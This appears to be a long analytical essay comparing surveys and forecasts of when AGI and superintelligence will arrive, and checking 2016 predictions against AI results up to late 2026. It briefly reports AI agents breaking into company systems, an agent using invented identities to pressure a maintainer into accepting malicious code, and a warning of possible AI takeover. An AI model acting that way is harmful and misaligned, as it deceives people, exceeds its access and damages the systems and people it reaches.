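The panel asked about a method, not a date, so its result can't be set beside Etzioni's 92.5% to show that AAAI's members still think AGI is far away. A researcher might think that larger versions of today's models will never amount to AGI, but that two missing ideas will probably turn up within ten years. That researcher would belong to the sceptical 76%. Another might think that scaling is certain to work, but that shortages of chips and electricity will delay AGI until 2060. That researcher would fall outside the 76% despite expecting AGI decades later than the first.

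Both opinions can easily exist in one community. AAAI's own conference was among the venues in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and some of the people who doubt that scaling is enough may well also expect HLMI in the 2040s.

It would also be hard to tell whether the 76% were right. By 2025, besides making language models bigger, companies were training them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, letting them reason at length before replying, and connecting them to search engines and other software. If a system built this way became an AGI, members would disagree about whether scaling or new ideas had produced it. A question about dates avoids this problem, though it also needs an agreed definition of AGI.

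In the same survey, 70% of members rejected the idea that AGI research should stop until there was a way to control such systems fully. But 77% thought it more important to design AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI directly.

### Universities and laboratories

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues, a team led from University College London (UCL), published a survey with more than 4,000 respondents, even more than AI Impacts had. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts compares the methods of the two surveys and finds the larger one weaker in most respects. Only 4% of those invited replied, which implies that the team wrote to about 100,000 people. The team apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and does not seem to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the response rate supports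 her. A sample of 4,000 has a very small margin of random error, but the results are still biased if the 96% who did not reply think differently.

A better argument for surveys like UCL's is that researchers are worth asking about more than dates and probabilities. Asking them for the probability of extinction assumes they have special insight into the future, and it leaves out most of what they disagree about, such as which risks deserve attention and what their field is for. They may be better qualified to answer those questions.

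In the summer of 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at universities and leading AI companies about AI that automates AI research. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do.

Twenty-five people are too few for percentages to mean much, but the difference is plausible and has at least two explanations. Company researchers work with unreleased models and know how much of their own work those models already do. They also chose to join a company whose stated aim is to build AGI, and they own shares that will be worth more if it succeeds. The interviews can't separate these explanations, so it's unclear whether to trust the company researchers' views or discount them.

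The same difference could affect every survey in this section, since most reach people through academic papers or a learned society. Two thirds of AAAI's respondents in 2025 were academics. If staff at the leading companies do know more about how fast AI is improving, the surveys will tend to give dates that are too late.

Researchers also differ in how much they know about the arguments for concern. In a survey of AI experts from early 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried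 look for them.

### Should AI development slow down?

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on the most recent survey of researchers to attract attention. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

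Three years earlier, opinion had leaned the other way. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster progress was chosen by 39%, the current speed by 27%, and slower progress by 35%, including 5% who chose much slower. The AAAI members who opposed a halt in 2025 also seem to hold very different views from the majority that Sandle describes.

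Some of the change may come from differences between the questions. Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress everywhere, and their options did not include stopping. The AAAI panel asked about completely halting one kind of research, which is much stronger than slowing down. A person could have opposed that halt in 2025 and favoured a slower pace in 2026 without changing their mind. Still, AI agents had broken into several companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and that probably affected the views of the people who build them.

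We can't infer when researchers expect superintelligence from their wish to slow down either. One researcher may want to slow down because superintelligence seems only a few years away, and another because companies can't reliably control the systems they already have.

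## How far have other forecasts shortened in the 2020s?

Surveys of researchers are often published a year or more after people answer them. Other forecasters publicly revise their dates every few months, or even daily, and most now expect advanced AI far sooner than they did in 2020. Many moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Their forecasts still differ by decades, and only a few are about superintelligence in the sense of Etzioni's question.

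### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into one probability distribution. In August 2020 it opened a question on when somebody would devise, test and announce the first "general AI system". To count, a single system must pass for human in a long conversation with sceptical judges, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

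*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the median in 2020 was about 50 years away. By February 2025, the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It had moved back to June 2033 by that October, according to figures shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020). 80,000 Hours reports that the median was still 2033 in February 2026 and says it had moved two years later over the previous year, but the February 2025 median was three years earlier.

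Wiblin (2026) describes the same swing across the AI world. Short timelines spread in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, but by the end of the year many people's forecast dates were later than they had been before those models came out.

The lengthening has since disappeared. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030.

| Forecast made | Median for general AI | Middle half of the distribution |
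|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecasters' estimated date ended up within seven months of their early 2025 estimate, but with less uncertainty, as the middle half of the distribution now covers about eight and a half years instead of eleven and a half. They also gave very little weight to the view, held by a quarter of the AAAI fellows, that superintelligence will never arrive. In February 2025 they put only a 1.7% chance on general AI arriving after 2199 or never.

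80,000 Hours finds the definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most office work and still fail the model car requirement. But a system could also meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't manage a long project or have an original scientific idea.

Metaculus also has one of the few forecasts of superintelligence itself. Its users expect a "weakly general" system, which has to meet an easier set of tests, in September 2027, and the first superintelligent AI 28 months later. Adding the two medians gives about January 2030, eleven years before the end of Etzioni's 25-year period. This is also ten months before the median for the general AI system, even though that is supposed to be the lesser achievement. The model car test may explain some of the discrepancy, and so may the difference in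 who answered, since only 357 people forecast the gap and about 1,900 forecast general AI. The middle half of the distribution for the gap runs from eight months to almost ten years, so the January 2030 date is very rough.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the main results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

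LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The definition is demanding, since a system that outdid nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not count. Unlike HLMI, this kind of AGI needs no physical skill and can cost more than a person, but it has to beat very good professionals.

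The forecasts were also about the panel's agreement rather than directly about when such a system would exist. Panelists forecast whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that it existed, and if so in what year. This probably makes the dates later. If a system met the definition in 2035 but most panelists accepted this only in 2040, the correct answer would be 2040. A panelist who was sure that AGI would arrive might still give less than 100%, because the others might never agree.

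The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date applies only within the 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For 2041, a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 points gives

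0.8 × (25% + 2/11 × 25%) ≈ 24%

The overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50/80). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so it falls around 2057 or 2058. Multiplying two medians is not strictly correct, but a more careful calculation would be unlikely to change these results much.

The LEAP experts of spring 2026 gave AGI roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2041, while 7.5% of the fellows expected superintelligence by then. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a probability of AGI and the second is the share of people who expected superintelligence. The typical LEAP expert would have agreed with most of the fellows, because someone who sees a 76% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2041 would hardly expect superintelligence before then. If asked Etzioni's question afresh in 2026, that expert would probably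 still have answered "more than 25 years".

The 24% is also lower than the 30% chance of HLMI by 2041 that follows from the 2016 researcher survey, even though AI had advanced enormously since then. The rule about majority agreement and AI Impacts' method of averaging people's curves must each explain some of the difference.

The experts' answers to another question in the same wave suggest that they expect more of AI than their AGI dates imply. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, a total of 35% for something at least as important as agriculture. Either they think AI can transform society without being AGI, or the strict wording of the AGI question led them to give later dates.

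The average rating had risen slightly since summer 2025, by 0.2 of a level among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters. The panel answered six months before the news from Anthropic that led several other forecasters to revise their forecasts in November.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its members publish dates for several separate milestones:

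- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all such tasks.

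Only the last of these clearly matches the superintelligence in Etzioni's question. The group's dates for AGI refer to the top-expert-dominating AI.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces the AGI forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, over several years. The earliest dates were reconstructed from their other forecasts, and the April 2026 dates in the table apply a later shift of about a year and a half.

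| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In the winter of 2025–26 the group moved its dates later, and newspapers reported that it had postponed its prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the most likely single year, but both medians, the dates with even odds, were later. The newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer estimates of a different kind. The same distinction between the most likely date and the median applies to the fellows poll.

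Most of that delay came from improving the model rather than from disappointing news. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions for a milestone close to the automated coder. With Lifland's middle estimates, the date moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates for other inputs accounted for the rest.

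In April 2026, however, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By August they had a simpler way to estimate that date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the "uplift" *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the gain, *U* − 1, doubles every *d* months. The time until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder, *U*\*, is then

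*t* = *d* · log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

The result depends on how much AI helps programmers now, which is not well known. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo weighed this calculation against other evidence and settled on a median of November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April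 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but with a 10% chance of a date later than October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

The group made its largest recent change on 10 November, in response to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

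In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

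They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, but this moved later when they also accounted for the slower progress in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on information from one company, and some on what its employees think about their own productivity. The full model had also just failed to predict the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

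Other people moved their dates that month too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the military news site Defense One, describes experts who say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That is the early end of a range, so these experts could still think a much later date more likely.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several named forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about a possible event, not a median date for superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

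### Company leaders and safety leaders

The heads of AI companies have been giving early dates for longer than most forecasters. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected AGI in two to five years. A year later, Sarma and colleagues gave a range of one to four years for credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories. Both ranges run from about the beginning of 2027 to about 2030.

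Their targets differ, and many of them are vague. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, a target that doesn't cover medicine or law. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, roughly a system with the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

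People who work on AI safety give somewhat later dates than the company leaders but much earlier dates than most researchers. A February 2026 survey covered participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the middle half of answers ranged from about 2032 to 2037 for the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and from about 2028 to 2032 for a 25% chance.

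Forecasts based on computing power have shortened too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Tom Davidson, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, gave 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

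A cruder method is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it rivals the world economy. At the end of 2025 the leading companies took in about $20 billion a year, a figure growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years at that rate would bring their revenue to about $95 trillion, close to the size of the world economy. No industry has ever kept up such growth, so the extrapolation is better evidence of how fast AI companies were growing than of when AGI will arrive.

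### Superintelligence or something less

Most of these forecasts are about something easier to achieve than the superintelligence Etzioni asked about, so an early date for one of them does not directly contradict a fellow who answered "more than 25 years".

| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Date | Is it superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | July–October 2026 | One system passes four kinds of test | Median November 2030 | No |
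| Metaculus, superintelligent AI | July–October 2026 | Superintelligence follows weakly general AI | About 28 months later, so around early 2030 | Yes |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms very good professionals in non-physical work | Overall median in the late 2050s | No |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | Middle half of medians about 2032 to 2037 | No |
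| AI Futures Project, superhuman researcher | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No, only one field |
| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not quite |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | No |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Yes |

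The top-expert-dominating AI is the hardest to classify. It only has to equal the best people, which falls short of Bostrom's definition. In practice the difference may not last long, because a system that matched the best expert in every field would already know far more than any one person, and companies could run many copies of it.

### Why the groups are still decades apart

Two forecasters can give very different dates without disagreeing, because they are forecasting different milestones. If a company built an AI as good as any expert in December 2027 but used it only internally, that would meet the AI Futures Project's milestone but not LEAP's, because the system would not be on sale and most panelists could not judge it.

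But different definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. 80,000 Hours lists three groups that used Metaculus's definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by about 2048. In 2023, a team of forecasters called Samotsvety, who had followed AI much more closely, gave about the same chance by 2029. In January 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance by 2027. ChatGPT's release between the first two forecasts accounts for part of the gap, but people who choose to forecast AI also tend to expect a lot from it.

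The same kind of selection affects the safety leaders even more. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, or to attend a summit about it. Half of the safety leaders' median dates fell within about five years of one another, while the corresponding range for full automation in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders may agree only because they are similar people.

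People with good general forecasting skills do not consistently favour early or late dates. Superforecasters were among the most sceptical groups in 2022, but in LEAP they put AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 forecasting contest whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

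Company leaders have the same access to unreleased models as their researchers and an even stronger reason to give early dates, because the prospect of AGI attracts investors. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. Fundraising also doesn't explain every forecast of an early date. Shane Legg has given human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001, years before he co-founded DeepMind.

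The deepest disagreement is over what happens once AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up, but points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything else. Progress in other fields may have to wait for data that can only be collected outside AI companies. Tadepalli also suspects that a good part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from having more computing power for experiments. In September, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had also doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself.

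A single number in the AI Futures Project's model shows how this disagreement turns into decades. Once AI does all the research, let *b* be the time that each doubling of its research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a time *s*, then *n* doublings take

*s* · (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with *b* = 0.7, the group's old estimate, and 13 years with *b* = 1.2, its middle estimate at the end of 2025. These figures leave out growth in computing power and further gains from automated coding, which would shorten both times. Even then the group was very unsure, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

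METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is evidence about how soon AI might take over the research, but it hardly constrains *b*, which describes what happens afterwards. No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so forecasters still have to guess whether the doublings would get faster or slower.

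## How do the 2016 answers hold up against what AI has done?

We can now check one of Etzioni's four options, that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, because that period ended in March 2026.

| Answer | Fellows | Standing in December 2026 | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | Wrong | Already settled |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | Open | No superintelligence by March 2041 |
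| In more than 25 years | 54 | Open | Superintelligence before March 2041 |
| Never | 20 | Open | Superintelligence at any time |

Of the 80 fellows, 74 will have been wrong if superintelligence arrives before March 2041, and the other six will have been wrong if it doesn't. In the second case, it still won't be clear which of the 74 are right, because superintelligence could always arrive later, so the answer "never" can't be confirmed.

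The fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive in the first ten years, but they deserve little credit for it. Of the two imaginary fellows who both ticked "more than 25 years", one gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by March 2026 and the other gave it none. The first thought the actual outcome 90% likely and the second thought it certain, so the evidence favours the second by only ten to nine. The first fellow had also put a 30% chance on superintelligence arriving in the following fifteen years. Now that the first ten years have passed without it, that chance rises to 30/90, or one in three, assuming the fellow has learned nothing else.

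### Did anything meet Bostrom's definition by March 2026?

All this assumes that superintelligence had not arrived by March. Under the definition in Etzioni's question, a superintelligence must be clearly better than the best people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. No system came close to meeting all of that, though some parts are easier to check than others.

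AI does not meet the "practically every field" standard even in programming, one of the things it does best. Todd notes that models first managed three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in April 2026. In March, then, the best models could not yet reliably do three hours of a skilled programmer's work, let alone outperform the best programmers.

The case for scientific creativity is much stronger now than it was in March. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first solution of a fairly famous mathematical problem by a language model to 20 May, about ten weeks after the ten-year period ended, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The larger results all came in the autumn.

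General wisdom has no agreed test, but METR has tested models on some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR published these results in November, and models from March are unlikely to have done better.

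Social skill is the hardest part to judge. Chatbots converse fluently, but Bostrom's standard is the best human negotiator or teacher. OpenAI had planned to track persuasion, one such skill, but dropped it from its risk framework in April 2025. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. One failure proves little about what models can do, but you would expect a system with much better social skills than people to have succeeded.

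The word "practically" allows for a few exceptions, but not for wisdom, social skill and most of science together, so the ten-year answer was wrong on any fair reading.

### The researchers' 32 tasks

Nothing else in Etzioni's four percentages can be checked against what AI has done. The machine-learning researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey two months later left a much better record to check, because they also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, even if none of them tried.

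Levermore (2023) made the first systematic check in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He judged in February 2023 that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9. He compared the results with their forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, instead of six and a half, because of the definition of "feasible".

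Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of a task, *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, after Levermore revised his verdicts on two tasks. They would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they had been earlier by the same factor. The evidence of early 2023 therefore gave no general reason to move their dates in either direction.

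But 0.21 is only slightly better than guessing. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks, but guessed that about nine in 32 would be done and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. This is partly because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure the researchers had given, which made their forecasts look worse. When he assigned the forecasts to the tasks at random, the score was much worse, at 0.31. That suggests the researchers did know something about which tasks would come first, though he tried only one random arrangement.

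Their errors followed a pattern across types of task. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Levermore left out the half of the sample who gave probabilities for fixed years, because the first of those years was 2026. That date has now passed. The table compares both kinds of forecast for eight of the tasks with what happened. The years come from the combined forecasts of Grace and colleagues, and the probabilities are the medians AI Impacts published for the fixed-years group.

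| Task | Even chance by | Chance by mid-2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 90% | Late: it had not happened by spring 2020, and Levermore found games behind schedule in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Late: Levermore found robotics behind schedule in 2023 |
| Write simple Python algorithms from a specification and examples | 2024 | 50% | Early: Levermore found coding ahead of schedule in 2023 |
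| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 50% | Probably early: DeepMind's Agent57 passed a human baseline on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 25% | Early: Levermore found text generation ahead of schedule in 2023 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | 1% | Not due for decades, and hard to judge |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Early, judging by the 94% that Todd reports on the FrontierMath benchmark |
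| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 5% | Early, except perhaps for "autonomously": Williams counts 706 significant results in one release |

Reaching the best-seller list is a poor test of writing ability because it depends on publishers, publicity and the author's name. A writer who used AI for most of a novel also might not admit it.

The forecasts for essay writing show how much a question's wording can affect a forecaster's apparent accuracy. People asked for a year gave AI an even chance of writing essays by 2023, which looks very accurate because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People from the same population who were asked for probabilities gave only a 25% chance by 2026 and did not reach 50% until 2036, which looks more than ten years too slow.

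The forecasts about mathematics did badly whichever way the question was worded. Researchers asked for a year put an even chance of publishable theorems 50 years away, and those asked for probabilities gave only 40% after 50 years. OpenAI released its 706 results in October 2026, a few months after the ten-year mark in June. The task still counts as feasible by June, because "feasible" requires only that a laboratory could have done it within a year of then, and OpenAI evidently could. A forecast of 5% for something that happens adds 0.90 to the sum in the Brier formula, so the two mathematical tasks alone would add almost 0.06 to an average over all 32.

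The strict wording of the theorem task leaves some room for argument. It requires the machine to work autonomously and to think of the theorems as well as prove them, whereas the best-known results of 2026 answered questions people had asked long before.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that the company wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hours earlier, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had reported progress on a rival proof.

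On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x* · log *x*.

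The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers, so an error could survive only if every checker had a bug that missed it.

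Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the best-informed observers of AI in his field, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After AI had solved Navier–Stokes, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that it would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In December 2024, by Todd's account, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054, but AI did so 21 months later.

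It is not yet clear whether the proof shows the scientific creativity that Bostrom's definition requires. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. By that standard, a proof is about as good a sign of creativity as mathematics can provide. But Williams points out that this one is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet what new ideas it contains. Alpöge also did part of the thinking. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

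It is also unclear how far ahead of people the machine was. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, one person reached the same result alone at about the same time, and the achievement would show that the machine matched the best human brains in that field, not that it was much smarter than them.

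People disagree about what the result implies beyond mathematics. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether it marks the beginning of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI, one that people had named in advance. (Etzioni's own list of canaries included no mathematics.) Williams takes this seriously but describes another possibility, in which the ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, and models that can solve the hardest problems in the world still struggle to plan a wedding.

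### How long a task can AI do?

METR's time horizons allow a comparison over a longer period. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

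If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after about 6.2 more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. This extrapolation is not a forecast, and a model with that horizon would still fail half of its year-long tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis behind these figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. METR had averaged the times of successful attempts and treated the result as exact, although some people fail and some tasks have only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

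A factor of 2.3 would turn the latest figure of 27 hours into either 12 or 62. At the current pace, either change amounts to only about four months of progress. A bias that changed the doubling time would matter more. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias of this kind that the public data can't rule out.

The larger doubt is about what the tasks leave out. Companies have improved models at programming and mathematics by training them on problems that a computer can mark. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people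 and organisations to set the pace of its effects. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as unsurprised by the models' failures on METR's judgement tasks and pleased that METR had begun to test them.

One of the fellows made a similar objection in 2016, writing that the world is not neatly divided into single-problem questions. Half of that objection no longer holds, because a single model now writes essays, programs and proofs, while each system in 2016 did one thing. But models are still weak on the many important problems that have no set standard for grading answers.

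### How much of the research does AI do?

If AI could take over AI research, progress in other fields might follow quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought such a takeover was very remote. Their median estimate of the chance that machines could fully replace AI researchers was 0% within ten years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50, according to AI Impacts.

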